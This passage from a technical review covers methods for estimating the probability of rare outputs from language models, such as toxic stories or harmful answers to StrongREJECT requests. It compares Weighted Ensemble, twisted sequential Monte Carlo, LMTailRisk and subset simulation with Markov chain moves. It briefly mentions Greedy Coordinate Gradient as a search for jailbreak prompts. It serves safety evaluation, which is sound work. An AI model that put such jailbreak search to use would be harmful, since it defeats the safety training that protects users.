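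The main design choice is which distribution the prefixes should follow before the text is finished. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier work on language models used quantities that one can compute from the current token or a few tokens ahead. This does not help when only the finished text determines the outcome. They therefore aim for the prefixes of texts that do show the event, with a distribution proportional to

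$$P(x_{1:t})\,\hat\psi_t(x_{1:t}),$$

where $\hat\psi_t$ is the twist function, the learned approximation to $\psi$.

The program can draw the next token $v$ with probability proportional to $P(v \mid x_{1:t})\,\hat\psi_{t+1}(x_{1:t}, v)$ and multiply the particle's weight by

$$\frac{\sum_v P(v \mid x_{1:t})\,\hat\psi_{t+1}(x_{1:t}, v)}{\hat\psi_t(x_{1:t})}.$$

If the twist function were exact, the numerator would equal the denominator, because $\psi$ is a martingale, so every factor would be 1. Every completion would show the event. Before the first token, the sum in the numerator would be $p$, so a single run would give the exact answer. With a learned twist function, the factors vary, which causes the error. Resampling by weight partly corrects this by dropping prefixes that the twist function valued too highly.

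A bad choice of bins in Weighted Ensemble can waste particles, but the method still samples every text from the model's own probabilities. A bad twist function is riskier because it can steer sampling away from some texts that count as the event. Those texts then appear very rarely and with very large weights, so most runs underestimate $p$.

Training, like estimation, is difficult because the target outputs are rare. For the cabinet prompt, a set of 10,240 ordinary completions contains a toxic one only about 12% of the time, so a training set of that size usually has no positive examples. One solution is to start with a more common event. If a tenth of completions reach some lower score, 1,000 completions provide about 100 positive examples. The twist function learned from them makes high scores more common, which provides examples for a higher threshold, and so on.

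*Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* takes this approach, according to Xun and colleagues. Four of the five people who wrote the Weighted Ensemble study wrote this paper, which is dated August 2026. Liu and colleagues list it among the methods that learn a proposal, the altered distribution from which the program samples. But their experiments compare Weighted Ensemble only with the 2024 version and one other trained method, so it is still unclear whether training through successive levels works better than branching with the original model.

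### Comparison with trained proposals

The other trained method in the study is LMTailRisk, by Angell and colleagues (2026). It repeatedly picks the highest-scoring samples and adjusts the proposal to make such samples more likely.

For the cabinet prompt, twisted sequential Monte Carlo averaged $1.37 \times 10^{-5}$ with a standard deviation of $4.31 \times 10^{-5}$, and 12.5% of its runs returned zero. LMTailRisk averaged $1.67 \times 10^{-5}$ with a standard deviation of $3.72 \times 10^{-5}$, and 10.9% of its runs returned zero. Liu and colleagues do not report gains for these methods, but their formula gives gains of about 0.47 and 0.62, respectively, so direct sampling with the same budget would have been more accurate than either method.

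However, both methods used 10,240 of their 14,336 samples to train the proposal, which left 4,096 for the estimate. Counting only those 4,096 raises the gains by a factor of 3.5, to about 1.6 and 2.2. The second matches the best gain for Weighted Ensemble. Weighted Ensemble is therefore the better choice for one quick estimate, because it needs no training. If someone trained once and then drew millions of samples for the same prompt and event, training would take up only a small share of the samples. The experiments do not show which approach is better in that case.

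### Harmful requests to larger models

Liu and colleagues also tested two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for harmful answers. A separate model scores each answer from 0 to 1. In one request, a parent asks how to convince two children that phones will give them cancer. Answers had 256 tokens, with checkpoints every 16 tokens and a switch from clusters to the event score after token 96. Each method had 1,024 samples per run and five runs, and the reference came from 10,000 direct samples. These are the average estimates for three of the six categories with Llama:

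| Category | Reference | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | LMTailRisk | Weighted Ensemble, score only | Weighted Ensemble, clusters then score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18% | 1.79% | 1.77% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.79% | 2.13% | 2.06% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0% | 0.57% | 0.40% | 0.31% |

Weighted Ensemble with clusters came closest to the reference in all six categories for both models. This is unlikely to have happened by chance in all twelve cases, so it was probably the best of these four methods under these conditions.

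But these events are not rare. At a probability of 2.59%, 1,024 direct samples contain about 27 hits and give a relative error of 19%. If the reported spreads are standard deviations between runs, as they are for the toxic stories, the gain formula gives about 0.9 for disinformation, 0.6 for hate and harassment, and 5.3 for illegal goods. None of these values is reliable, because a variance estimated from five runs can be off by a factor of several. They still show that the closest estimate in the table may be no closer than one from direct sampling, which Liu and colleagues did not include at the same budget.

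The share of harmful answers supports the same conclusion. For hate and harassment, 2.33% of Weighted Ensemble's final answers were harmful, compared with 3.79% under ordinary sampling. For disinformation, 2.90% were harmful, barely above the rate under ordinary sampling. In the toxic stories, by contrast, the same kind of binning raised the share of hits from about one in 80,000 to 77%.

The trained methods seem to have failed to learn. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo produced harmful answers in 1.56% of cases for disinformation and 1.17% for hate and harassment, both lower than the untouched model's rates. It had only 768 samples for training and 256 for the estimate, so Weighted Ensemble's better result here is little evidence of how it would compare with a well-trained proposal.

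The choice of model may explain why harmful answers were so common. Liu and colleagues describe both models as safety-aligned, but the identifier they give for Llama lacks the suffix "Instruct" and so refers to the base version. A test on a model that almost always refuses, where harmful answers have a probability near $10^{-6}$, would be much closer to the problem that motivates the work.

Weighted Ensemble was also faster than the trained methods. With Llama on a single consumer graphics card, it took 90 minutes, while twisted sequential Monte Carlo took 109 and LMTailRisk took 176.

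### Changing the event afterwards

A company may want to re-evaluate old samples when its definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues tested this with the rhinoceros prompt by running every method for a toxicity threshold of 5, then lowering the threshold to 3 without generating new text. The lower threshold raised the reference probability from $4.39 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.89 \times 10^{-4}$.

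Weighted Ensemble estimated the probability of the new event as $2.85 \times 10^{-4}$ with last-layer clusters and $3.30 \times 10^{-4}$ with the event score alone. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave $1.13 \times 10^{-4}$ and LMTailRisk $1.21 \times 10^{-4}$, so both missed more than half of the probability. This comparison is the best supported in the study because the reference for the lower threshold rests on about 303 hits and has an error of 6%, far less than these differences.

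The trained methods fail because they learned to produce texts that score above 5 and rarely write one that scores between 3 and 5. Let $\rho$ be the share of the new event's probability that comes from the added texts, and $\eta$ the chance that the old proposal produces one of them. For $N$ independent samples, Liu and colleagues prove that the relative variance is at least

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\rho^2}{\eta} - 1\right).$$

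In this test, $\rho$ is about 0.85. If the old proposal produced such a text once in 10,000 samples, the error with 4,096 samples would be at least 132%. A perfect proposal for the old event would never produce one, so reweighting its samples could not recover the missing part.

Weighted Ensemble's estimate is unbiased for any new definition of the event, because the weights are defined relative to the original model, not the event. Direct Monte Carlo estimates are also unbiased for any new definition. An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate, though. Lowering a threshold is an easy change, because the event becomes more common and stays similar to the old one. If the new definition concerned, say, medical misinformation instead of insults, the old bins would have been close to random for it, and random bins did worse than direct sampling.

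### Textbook splitting on prefixes

No published experiment on prefixes appears to use textbook adaptive multilevel splitting, which sets levels from the particles' own scores and starts new branches from the survivors. One could easily have been missed, since the field is young and most of its papers are recent preprints. Parulekar and Liu use the textbook algorithm on vectors inside the model, not on text. RARETRAP, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applies subset simulation to complete prompt-response pairs.

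The nearest result, a gain of 0.38 for Weighted Ensemble with the event score throughout, is not encouraging, but it does not settle how textbook splitting would perform. Adaptive splitting ranks finished completions by the highest score they reached along the way, so it would not have to rank stories by their first four tokens. It would also give all surviving particles the same weight, which avoids occasional hits with very large weights. But it has to finish every completion before it can discard any. A direct comparison on the cabinet prompt would take little compute, since the stories are only 20 tokens long.

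## Which Markov chain moves can refresh a completion inside a level?

In the worked case of subset simulation, the algorithm keeps the best 100 of 1,000 completions and needs 900 more above the level. The new ones should follow the model's own distribution with everything below the level cut away:

$$\pi_\gamma(x) = \frac{P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{R(x)\ge\gamma\}}{P(R(X)\ge\gamma)}.$$

Copying each of the 100 survivors ten times restores the population but adds no new text. With copying alone, the best 100 at the next level would be copies of ten completions, and at the level after that, copies of one. No score could exceed the highest of the first 1,000 draws. The algorithm therefore has to change the copies with a Markov chain move that preserves $\pi_\gamma$, meaning that if a completion follows this distribution before the move, it still follows it afterwards.

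The Metropolis–Hastings rule provides such moves. It extends the Metropolis rule to proposals that are more likely in one direction than in the other. If $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$, the program accepts the proposal with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi_\gamma(x')\,q(x \mid x')}{\pi_\gamma(x)\,q(x' \mid x)}\right).$$

When the program rejects a proposed change, it keeps the old text and counts it again as the next sample. Retrying until a change is accepted would give too much weight to texts that are easy to change.

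The survivors of a fixed level already follow $\pi_\gamma$ because they are draws that cleared it, so the chain needs no warm-up. Even a move that does nothing would preserve this distribution, so a useful move must also be able to reach every completion above the level, given enough steps.

### Rewriting the ending

Suffix resampling cuts the completion at some position and has the model write a new ending. With every completion padded to $T$ tokens as before, draw the number of tokens to keep, $c$, uniformly from 0 to $T-1$. The old and new texts share their first $c$ tokens, so the ratio of their probabilities involves only the endings:

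$$\frac{P(x')}{P(x)} = \frac{P(x'_{c+1:T} \mid x_{1:c})}{P(x_{c+1:T} \mid x_{1:c})}.$$

The model proposes the new ending with the probability in the numerator, and it would propose the old ending from the same cut with the probability in the denominator. The proposal ratio is therefore the inverse of this fraction, so the two cancel and only the level condition remains. The program accepts the new text exactly when $R(x') \ge \gamma$.

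This rule requires no probabilities. Dorman and colleagues point out that their version of the move, which uses a different target, works through an API that returns only text. For a given cut, the chance of acceptance is the chance that a fresh continuation of $x_{1:c}$ clears the level. This is the prefix value function with the current level in place of the final event.

The range of allowed cuts determines which completions a chain can reach. With $c = 0$, the model writes a completely new completion, so any text is reachable in one step, though perhaps with a tiny chance of acceptance. The pseudocode from Dorman and colleagues always keeps at least the first generated token, so a chain can never change it. This probably does no harm for their main prompt, which ends in "rhinoc" and leaves little doubt about what comes next, but it could with a more open prompt.

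If the program instead draws the cut from the positions of the current text, it picks a given cut with probability $1/|x|$ from the old text and $1/|x'|$ from the new one, where $|x|$ is the length in tokens. This difference does not cancel, and the acceptance probability becomes

$$\mathbf{1}\{R(x')\ge\gamma\}\;\min\left(1,\; \frac{|x|}{|x'|}\right).$$

A move from 100 tokens to 200 then succeeds half the time if the new text clears the level, while the reverse move always succeeds. Leaving out the factor would weight every completion by its length, making 200-token texts twice as common relative to 100-token texts as they should be. The estimate would probably be too high for an event such as toxicity, which has more chances to occur in a long text. The padded version doesn't need the factor. If the cut falls after the end of a short text, the move leaves the text unchanged and generates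 no tokens.

### From molecules to translations

Chemists have used the equivalent of suffix resampling for decades to study rare transitions, such as a molecule switching between two stable shapes. In transition path sampling, each particle is a whole trajectory. *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations* (2009) describes the method's most common move, "shooting", which generates a new trajectory from an old one and can accept it only if it still joins the two stable states. Many versions simulate both forwards and backwards from a chosen point. The *Practical guide to replica exchange transition interface sampling and forward flux sampling* (2022) also describes one-way shooting, which replaces only part of the trajectory. Suffix resampling is one-way shooting in the forward direction, the only direction in which an autoregressive model can generate text.

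Transition interface sampling is the closest relative of subset simulation. It keeps a separate collection of trajectories for each of a series of interfaces, which correspond to levels. In *A Novel Path Sampling Method for the Calculation of Rate Constants*, the algorithm rejects a new trajectory that misses the interface and otherwise accepts it with a probability that depends on its length. Van Erp and Bolhuis, in *Elaborating Transition Interface Sampling Methods*, list variable trajectory length as one reason the method is more efficient than standard transition path sampling.

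The same algorithm would save tokens if it drew the random number $u$ for the acceptance test before generating the new text. The new text can pass the length test only if $|x'| \le |x|/u$, so generation can stop as soon as the text exceeds this limit. If the current text has 100 tokens and $u = 0.8$, generation stops once the new text exceeds 125 tokens.

More elaborate ways of choosing the cut require their own corrections to the acceptance rule. Falkner and Coretti (2024), in *Revisiting Shooting Point Monte Carlo Methods for Transition Path Sampling*, found that two existing methods with flexible path lengths needed amended acceptance rules once they accounted for each shooting point's dependence on the one before. A similar issue arises for text if the program favors cuts where the model is uncertain, for example by picking each cut with probability proportional to the entropy of the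 next token. The entropy at the cut is the same for the old and new texts because it depends only on their shared prefix, but the total over all positions differs. The acceptance ratio therefore includes the old text's total entropy divided by the new text's.

In *QUEST*, Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied suffix resampling to machine translation. Their main target weights each translation by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is a quality score and $\beta$ controls how strongly the target favours high scores. This target does not include the model's probability, so that probability does not cancel in the acceptance rule and the program has to compute it. They also derive the rule for a target that multiplies $e^{r/\beta}$ by the model's probability, where only the change in quality and the length factor remain. Replacing $e^{r/\beta}$ with the level condition in this second target gives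 the rule above.

(Their pseudocode, as printed, records only accepted translations, although their text describes the correct rule of repeating the old one after a rejection. That may not matter much for collecting good translations, but it would bias a probability estimate.)

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used the move to solve reasoning problems without further training. Their target is proportional to $P(x)^\alpha$ with $\alpha = 4$, which favours texts that are probable as a whole. They generate the endings at a low temperature, so the probabilities under the model and under the altered sampler both enter the acceptance ratio. For a generator $Q$ other than the model itself, the corresponding ratio for $\pi_\gamma$ is

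$$\frac{P(x'_{c+1:T} \mid x_{1:c})\;Q(x_{c+1:T} \mid x_{1:c})}{P(x_{c+1:T} \mid x_{1:c})\;Q(x'_{c+1:T} \mid x_{1:c})}\;\mathbf{1}\{R(x')\ge\gamma\}.$$

A generator that produces toxic endings more often would reach the level more often, but the program would need the probability of every regenerated token under both $P$ and $Q$.

Karan and Du's sampler raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of mathematics problems from 49.6% to 74.8%, although low-temperature sampling alone reached 69.0%. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the sampler with a different model on 90 harder competition problems, and accuracy was 10.0% with or without it. On the competition problems overall, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Neither result shows whether the chain reached its target distribution, which it must do to estimate a probability but need not do to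 get a right answer. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title as Karan and Du's paper, keeps the sampler but cuts at high-entropy positions instead of uniformly chosen ones.

### Changing one token

Suffix resampling throws away everything after the cut, including whatever put the text above the level. Changing a single token looks gentler. Suppose the program replaces token $a$ at position $i$ with token $b$. The ratio of the two texts' probabilities is

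$$\frac{P(x')}{P(x)} = \frac{P(b \mid x_{1:i-1})}{P(a \mid x_{1:i-1})}\;\prod_{s=i+1}^{T} \frac{P(x_s \mid x'_{1:s-1})}{P(x_s \mid x_{1:s-1})}.$$

If the program draws $b$ from the model's next-token probabilities at position $i$, the first fraction cancels against the proposal, but the product remains because each later token now follows a different prefix. The program has to run the model over the rest of the text to compute this product. If the new text clears the level, the program accepts it with probability equal to the product, or 1 if the product exceeds 1.

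The product is usually tiny for fluent text. Suppose a story mentions a girl called Lily six times and the program changes the first mention to "Tom". If each of the other five mentions falls from a probability of 0.5 to 0.005, the product is $10^{-10}$, even if nothing else in the story becomes less likely. A story about Tom may be just as probable as one about Lily, but a chain that changes one token at a time has to pass through stories that use both names to reach it.

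A Gibbs sampler draws the new token from its exact distribution given all the other tokens. Its acceptance ratio is always 1, but it would nearly always draw "Lily" again. It also has to compute the probability of the rest of the text for every candidate token, so practical versions limit the candidates to the tokens with the highest model probability at that position.

Faria and colleagues compared these moves on one randomly chosen sentence, generating 25,000 new translations from the same starting translation. Changing one token almost always lowered the quality score, whether they chose the token uniformly or with a Gibbs sampler. About half of the suffix resampling proposals raised it. One sentence is little evidence, but the result matches what we would expect from the formula. The starting translation's quality also matters, since a poor one is easier to improve.

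### When substitution works: random prompts

The product disappears in Wu and Hilton's random-prompt task because they draw each prompt token independently. The probability of a prompt is $p(x) = \prod_i p_i(x_i)$, so changing the token at position $i$ changes only the factor $p_i(x_i)$ and does not make later tokens less probable. The prompts are also not meant to be fluent.

Their Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling uses a smooth tilt instead of hard levels. The chain samples from

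$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{z(x)/\theta},$$

where $z(x)$ is the target token's logit and $\theta$ is a temperature. Prompts with a higher logit become more common, but none are forbidden.

To propose a change, the program picks a random position $i$ and computes the gradient of the logit there. The gradient gives a linear estimate, $g_v$, of how much each token $v$ would contribute to the logit. The program then draws the new token with probability proportional to $p_i(v)\,e^{g_v/\theta}$. Wu and Hilton adapted this method from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for prompts that make a model ignore its safety training.

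With $a$ the old token, $b$ the new one, and $g'$ the gradient after the change, the factors $p_i(a)$ and $p_i(b)$ cancel and the acceptance ratio is

$$\exp\left(\frac{z(x') - z(x) - g_b + g'_a}{\theta}\right)\frac{\sum_v p_i(v)\,e^{g_v/\theta}}{\sum_v p_i(v)\,e^{g'_v/\theta}}.$$

Rejections come from the model's nonlinearity. If the logit were linear in the token at position $i$, the gradient would be the same at $x$ and $x'$, and $z(x') - z(x)$ would equal $g_b - g_a$. The ratio would then be 1, and the program would accept every proposal.

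The samples follow $q$, so each sampled prompt is weighted by $e^{-z(x)/\theta}$ to correct for the tilt. The estimate is the weight of the prompts that produce the target token, divided by the total weight. Ordinary prompts have low logits and therefore large weights, but a strongly tilted chain may hardly visit them. The total weight is then too small and the estimate too high. Wu and Hilton report that other steps cause most of the error in practice. Subset simulation avoids reweighting between two distant distributions by moving through the levels one at a time.

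The experiments covered models with one, two and four layers and eight prompt distributions, with up to 256 target tokens for each combination of model and distribution. Prompts had between 21 and 34 tokens. The program ran 32 chains in parallel for 3,072 steps each, about 100 proposals per position, and discarded the first third as warm-up. This took about 98,000 model calls, 1.5 times the nominal budget, which doesn't count the backward passes that compute the gradients.

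The error measure is the Itakura–Saito loss, $p/\hat p - \ln(p/\hat p) - 1$, which is zero for a perfect estimate and penalises underestimates more than overestimates. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The middle column is for a simpler importance sampler that also uses gradients but chooses each prompt token independently.

| Model | Best constant guess | Independent tokens | Metropolis–Hastings |
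|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate that is 3.8 times too low or about 11 times too high. This is much better than direct sampling at the same budget, but still far from precise. Wu and Hilton think the Markov chain does better on larger models because it can find combinations of tokens that matter jointly. On the four-layer model, the chain's loss was 0.55 for prompts with a repeated pattern ("A for ... R for ..."), but 2.30 for strings of capitalised programming words, where the best constant guess had a loss of 2.49.

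These losses are also lower than the raw estimates would have given, because Wu and Hilton fit a correction curve for each method and distribution to the estimates for the other target tokens, whose true probabilities they knew. They also tuned $\theta$ on tokens with known probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. Someone estimating a single unknown probability would have to skip that correction or collect reference values first.

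The single-token move would be even simpler with hard levels. The program could draw the new token from $p_i$, without gradients, and accept it exactly when the prompt's score clears the level, because the prompt probabilities cancel as they do in suffix resampling. The program could still use gradients to propose better tokens, but the acceptance rule would have to correct for the proposal's preference for those tokens, since $\pi_\gamma$ gives no extra weight to scores far above the level.

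If another language model writes the prompts, however, the prompt tokens are no longer independent and the product over later tokens returns.

### Rewriting a block in the middle

A compromise is to replace several consecutive tokens and keep the text on both sides. An infilling model, which is trained to write a missing passage between two given ones, can propose the replacement. Let $\ell$ be the text before the block, $r$ the text after it, $m$ the old block and $m'$ the new one. If the program chooses the block's position uniformly and keeps its length fixed, the acceptance ratio is

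$$\frac{P(m' \mid \ell)\,P(r \mid \ell, m')}{P(m \mid \ell)\,P(r \mid \ell, m)}\;\frac{Q(m \mid \ell, r)}{Q(m' \mid \ell, r)}\;\mathbf{1}\{R(x')\ge\gamma\},$$

where $Q$ is the infilling model. If $Q$ matched the original model's distribution for the block given both sides, all the probabilities would cancel, and only the level condition would remain. In the Lily example, a good infilling model would read the later mentions and keep the name.

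No infilling model matches exactly, and errors add up over the block. Suppose $Q$'s log-probability for each token has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Under a normal approximation, the program would accept about 34% of 20-token blocks and 6% of 80-token blocks, before checking the level. Short blocks are therefore safer, but very short ones bring back the problems of single-token changes.

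Skipping the correction would be a mistake. Faria and colleagues cite earlier work on masked language models, which predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Filling in words one at a time with such a model does not give a valid Gibbs sampler, and the proposed remedy is to treat its predictions as proposals and accept or reject them with the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Dorman and colleagues expect infilling to help with longer generations but leave it to future work. In practice, both models should also divide text into the same tokens, because $P$ assigns probabilities to token sequences, and the same words can correspond to several sequences.

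### What each move requires

The table compares the moves for a completion of 200 tokens, assuming the program chooses positions uniformly and has stored the old text's probabilities. "Scored" tokens are existing tokens whose probability a model has to compute.

| Move | Tokens generated | Tokens scored | Access to the model | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix resampling | About 100 | None | Samples only | Everything after the cut |
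| One token | 1 | About 100 | Probabilities | One position |
| 20-token block with infilling | 20 | About 110 by the model, 20 by the infilling model | Probabilities from both models | One block, with the text on both sides fixed |

Wu and Hilton's gradient-guided move doesn't fit in this table because it changes a short prompt instead of a completion. It needs a forward and a backward pass over the prompt, and therefore access to the model's weights.

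A transformer scores 100 tokens much faster than it generates them, because it can score them all in one pass but has to generate them one at a time. Every move also needs a new value of $R$. In the translation experiments, running the chain for 128 steps generated about half as many tokens as drawing 128 independent translations, but took six hours instead of one for 2,000 source texts. Faria and colleagues attribute the longer running time to the steps running in sequence and to the large model that scores each translation. Running steps in sequence is less of a problem for subset simulation, because it can run a chain from each of its 100 survivors in parallel.

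Suffix resampling can in principle change any token, but changing an early one means resampling everything after it. Faria and colleagues found that accepted cuts were concentrated near the end of the sentence, especially when the target strongly favoured high quality. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), which uses Markov chain sampling to steer a model towards answers that a reward model scores highly, lists better proposal distributions as an open problem.

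Karan and Du reduce the computation needed for long rewrites by building the text in blocks. They run ten moves on the first 192 tokens, extend the text by another 192, run ten more moves, and so on. They estimate that this generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an average answer of 679 tokens. Their formula is an approximation for many blocks, but this answer has only four, and adding up the blocks directly gives a factor of about 13.5. The block scheme does not transfer directly to $\pi_\gamma$, because the level applies to the finished text, so unfinished text would need a substitute score.

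For subset simulation with six levels and 1,000 completions of 200 tokens, one suffix move per new sample would require about 650,000 generated tokens, including the initial draws. Direct Monte Carlo would need about 3.7 billion tokens for the idealised 23% error. With ten moves per new sample, subset simulation would need about 4.7 million tokens and 46,000 classifier calls, still far fewer than direct Monte Carlo. These figures assume that the moves produce nearly independent samples, so the actual reduction depends on how fast the chain mixes.

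## Do token moves mix as well as those of continuous subset simulation?

Token moves usually mix less well than those of continuous subset simulation. With continuous inputs, the program can make each step as small as the current level requires. Suffix resampling, which rewrites the end of the text, has no such setting. The program often accepts a short rewrite, but the opening of the text stays the same, and a long rewrite usually falls below the level and is rejected. Both kinds of move have trouble when the rare event can occur in several separate ways, but suffix resampling can do better in these cases than a small continuous step.

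### Steps of any size

Engineers usually first convert the uncertain inputs into independent standard normal variables through a one-to-one mapping, as Papaioannou, Betz and colleagues (2015) explain in *MCMC algorithms for Subset Simulation*. In the power-grid study by Liu and colleagues, for example, the inputs are three loads and two correlated wind speeds. Such a mapping turns them into five independent normal numbers, and its inverse turns any five such numbers back into loads and wind speeds.

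Let $z$ be the list of normal numbers for the current particle. The program proposes

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is a fresh list of standard normal numbers and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. The two parts have variances $\rho^2$ and $1-\rho^2$, which sum to 1, so $z'$ is standard normal whenever $z$ is. The move is also equally likely in both directions under the normal distribution, so the program accepts $z'$ exactly when its score clears the level, as in suffix resampling.

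A more obvious move adds a random step to every input and applies the Metropolis rule, but this fails when there are many inputs. With 100 inputs and steps of standard deviation 1, the program would accept only two or three proposals in a million, even with no level to reach. Au and Beck avoided this in 2001 by accepting or rejecting the change to each input separately. *On MCMC algorithm for Subset Simulation* derives the newer move as the limit of theirs when the number of hidden variables representing each input goes to infinity. The newer move requires choosing only the correlation between the old and new samples.

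That correlation sets the step size. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it is normal too. At a level that 10% of samples reach, $\rho = 0.6$ gives an acceptance rate of about 39%. At a level that one sample in 100,000 reaches, the same $\rho$ gives under 3%, and raising it to 0.93 restores the 39%. Papaioannou and colleagues propose a variant that adjusts the step size during the run, so nobody has to work out these values beforehand. *Optimality conditions for MCMC in rare event risk analysis* uses the gradient of the system's response to derive conditions for the step that minimises the correlation between successive samples.

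However, small steps make a chain mix slowly. With $\rho = 0.93$ and 39% acceptance, an input that does not affect the score still has a correlation of about 0.78 with its starting value after nine steps, the most a chain takes in the worked case of subset simulation.

### How correlation raises the error

If successive samples resemble each other, 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. Au and Beck's formula for the squared relative standard deviation at level $j$ accounts for this:

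$$\delta_j^2 = \frac{1-P_j}{N P_j}\,(1+\gamma_j), \qquad \gamma_j = 2\sum_{k=1}^{\ell-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{\ell}\right) r_j(k).$$

Here $P_j$ is the conditional probability of reaching the level and $\ell$ is the number of samples in each chain, including the seed. The term $r_j(k)$ is the correlation between whether a sample reaches the level and whether the sample $k$ steps later in the same chain does.

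With 100 seeds and 1,000 samples, each chain has $\ell = 10$ samples. Independent samples give $\gamma = 0$. If every chain only repeats its seed, all the correlations are 1 and $\gamma = 9$, so the 1,000 samples are as informative as 100 independent ones. At $\gamma = 3$, they are as informative as 250 independent ones.

For six levels with probability 0.1 each, independent samples gave a relative standard deviation of about 23%. The initial draws are still independent, so only the other five levels change. With $\gamma = 3$ at each of them, the total is

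$$\sqrt{0.009 + 5 \times 0.009 \times 4} = \sqrt{0.189} \approx 43\%.$$

With $\gamma = 9$ the error would be 68%, still far below the error of about 1,350% for direct Monte Carlo with 5,500 completions. Slow mixing can therefore remove much of the method's advantage in this calculation and still leave a useful estimate.

But the formula for $\delta_j$ assumes that chains from different seeds are unrelated, and adding the levels' variances assumes that the estimates at different levels are independent. Papaioannou and colleagues warn that the result usually understates the true error. In the power-grid study, the estimates varied by 33%, about twice what independent samples would give. Correlation within chains could explain this alone only if $\gamma$ were about 4.2 at every level after the first. Correlation between chains and between levels may account for part of it, but the samples are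 far from independent even in this problem with five continuous inputs.

### A short rewrite is not a small step

To compare suffix resampling on an equally simple problem, suppose a completion has 200 tokens, each adding an independent, normally distributed amount to the score. Resampling the last $m$ tokens gives a new score that has correlation $1 - m/200$ with the old one. Resampling 14 tokens therefore changes the score just as the continuous move does with $\rho = 0.93$, and at the one-in-100,000 level the program accepts about 39% of such proposals.

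The continuous move shifts every input slightly, so repeating it gradually replaces them all. The rewrite replaces 14 tokens completely, but repeating it replaces only the same 14, so the other 186 never change.

The program has to cut earlier to change the rest of the text. If it chooses the cut uniformly, it accepts about 9% of proposals at this level, and nearly all of those have late cuts. Only about one step in 1,000 changes anything in the first half of the text. Favouring late cuts more strongly as the level rises would keep the acceptance rate steady, as tuning $\rho$ does, but the program would then change the opening even less often.

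More moves can compensate for rejections if rejections are the only problem. If every accepted proposal were an independent sample, an acceptance rate of 9% would give $\gamma \approx 6.6$. Making ten moves for each new sample would reduce $\gamma$ to about 1.1. If these values applied at all five later levels, the relative standard deviation would fall from 59% to 32%.

The ten moves change the opening much less. A chain that produces nine new samples makes 90 moves, and it has only about an 8% chance of changing anything in the first half. The variety of openings therefore comes almost entirely from the 100 seeds.

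This happens because later tokens depend on earlier ones, not because tokens are discrete. In Wu and Hilton's random-prompt task, where the tokens are independent, the program could redraw any 14 tokens scattered through the text, with the same effect on the score and without keeping the opening fixed. In a completion, a change near the beginning requires either a new ending or an old ending that still fits.

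### Two routes to the same event

The fixed opening matters most when different openings lead to the event in different ways. Suppose that the first token is "a" or "b" with equal probability. The event requires the next ten tokens to all be "c" after "a", or all "d" after "b". Each required token has probability 1/2, so $p = 2^{-10}$. The score is the number of correct tokens between the first token and the first mistake.

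A completion with the event can switch routes only if the program cuts before the first token, draws the other letter and then gets ten correct tokens in a row. With the cut chosen uniformly from 11 positions, the probability per step is

$$\frac{1}{11} \times \frac12 \times \frac{1}{1{,}024} = \frac{1}{22{,}528}.$$

A single chain that starts on the "a" route would therefore take over 22,000 steps, on average, to produce its first hit with "b". Until then, the event would appear to happen only after "a". Changing one token at a time is no better, because replacing "a" with "b" leaves ten tokens that are now wrong.

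Switching is easier at lower levels:

| Correct tokens required | Chance of switching per step | Expected switches in 900 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/176 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 1/1,408 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 1/11,264 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1/22,528 | 0.04 |

Subset simulation does not need these switches here. About half of its 1,000 initial completions begin with each letter, and both groups are equally likely to pass each level, so both should still be present at the end, and the estimate would hardly change even if chance favoured one of them.

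The estimate may be wrong when one route starts out rare and becomes important only at the higher levels. Resampling can eliminate that route early, as in the example of stories with an unusual opening, and the Markov chain moves are unlikely to bring it back. If "b" had probability 0.001 instead of 1/2, switching to it would be 500 times less likely at every level in the table.

Parallel tempering might help. Dorman and colleagues suggest it for chains that get stuck, but did not test it. The program runs chains under several conditions at once and sometimes swaps their current texts. With hard levels, it would accept a swap between two levels exactly when the text from the lower one also clears the higher one. A chain with no level switches letters once in 22 steps, and swaps could carry the new opening to higher levels. But ordinary subset simulation finishes one level before it starts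 the next, so the program would have to keep chains running at all levels at the same time.

### Separate regions in continuous problems

Continuous subset simulation has the same weakness. Suppose failure means that one normal input is above 4.27 or below $-4.27$, each with probability $10^{-5}$. With $\rho = 0.93$, the chance of jumping from one region to the other in a single step is less than $10^{-100}$, so no chain will ever do it. Suffix resampling is far more likely to make the jump, with odds of 1 in 22,528 in the previous example, because it occasionally cuts before the first token and draws a completely new output. An engineer could get the same benefit in continuous subset simulation by sometimes setting $\rho = 0$.

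Kanjilal and Bect (2026) describe having several dominant failure regions as a prominent challenge in estimating failure probabilities. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) proposes a modified algorithm for cases where the shape of the input space or of the score prevents the chains from covering their target distribution.

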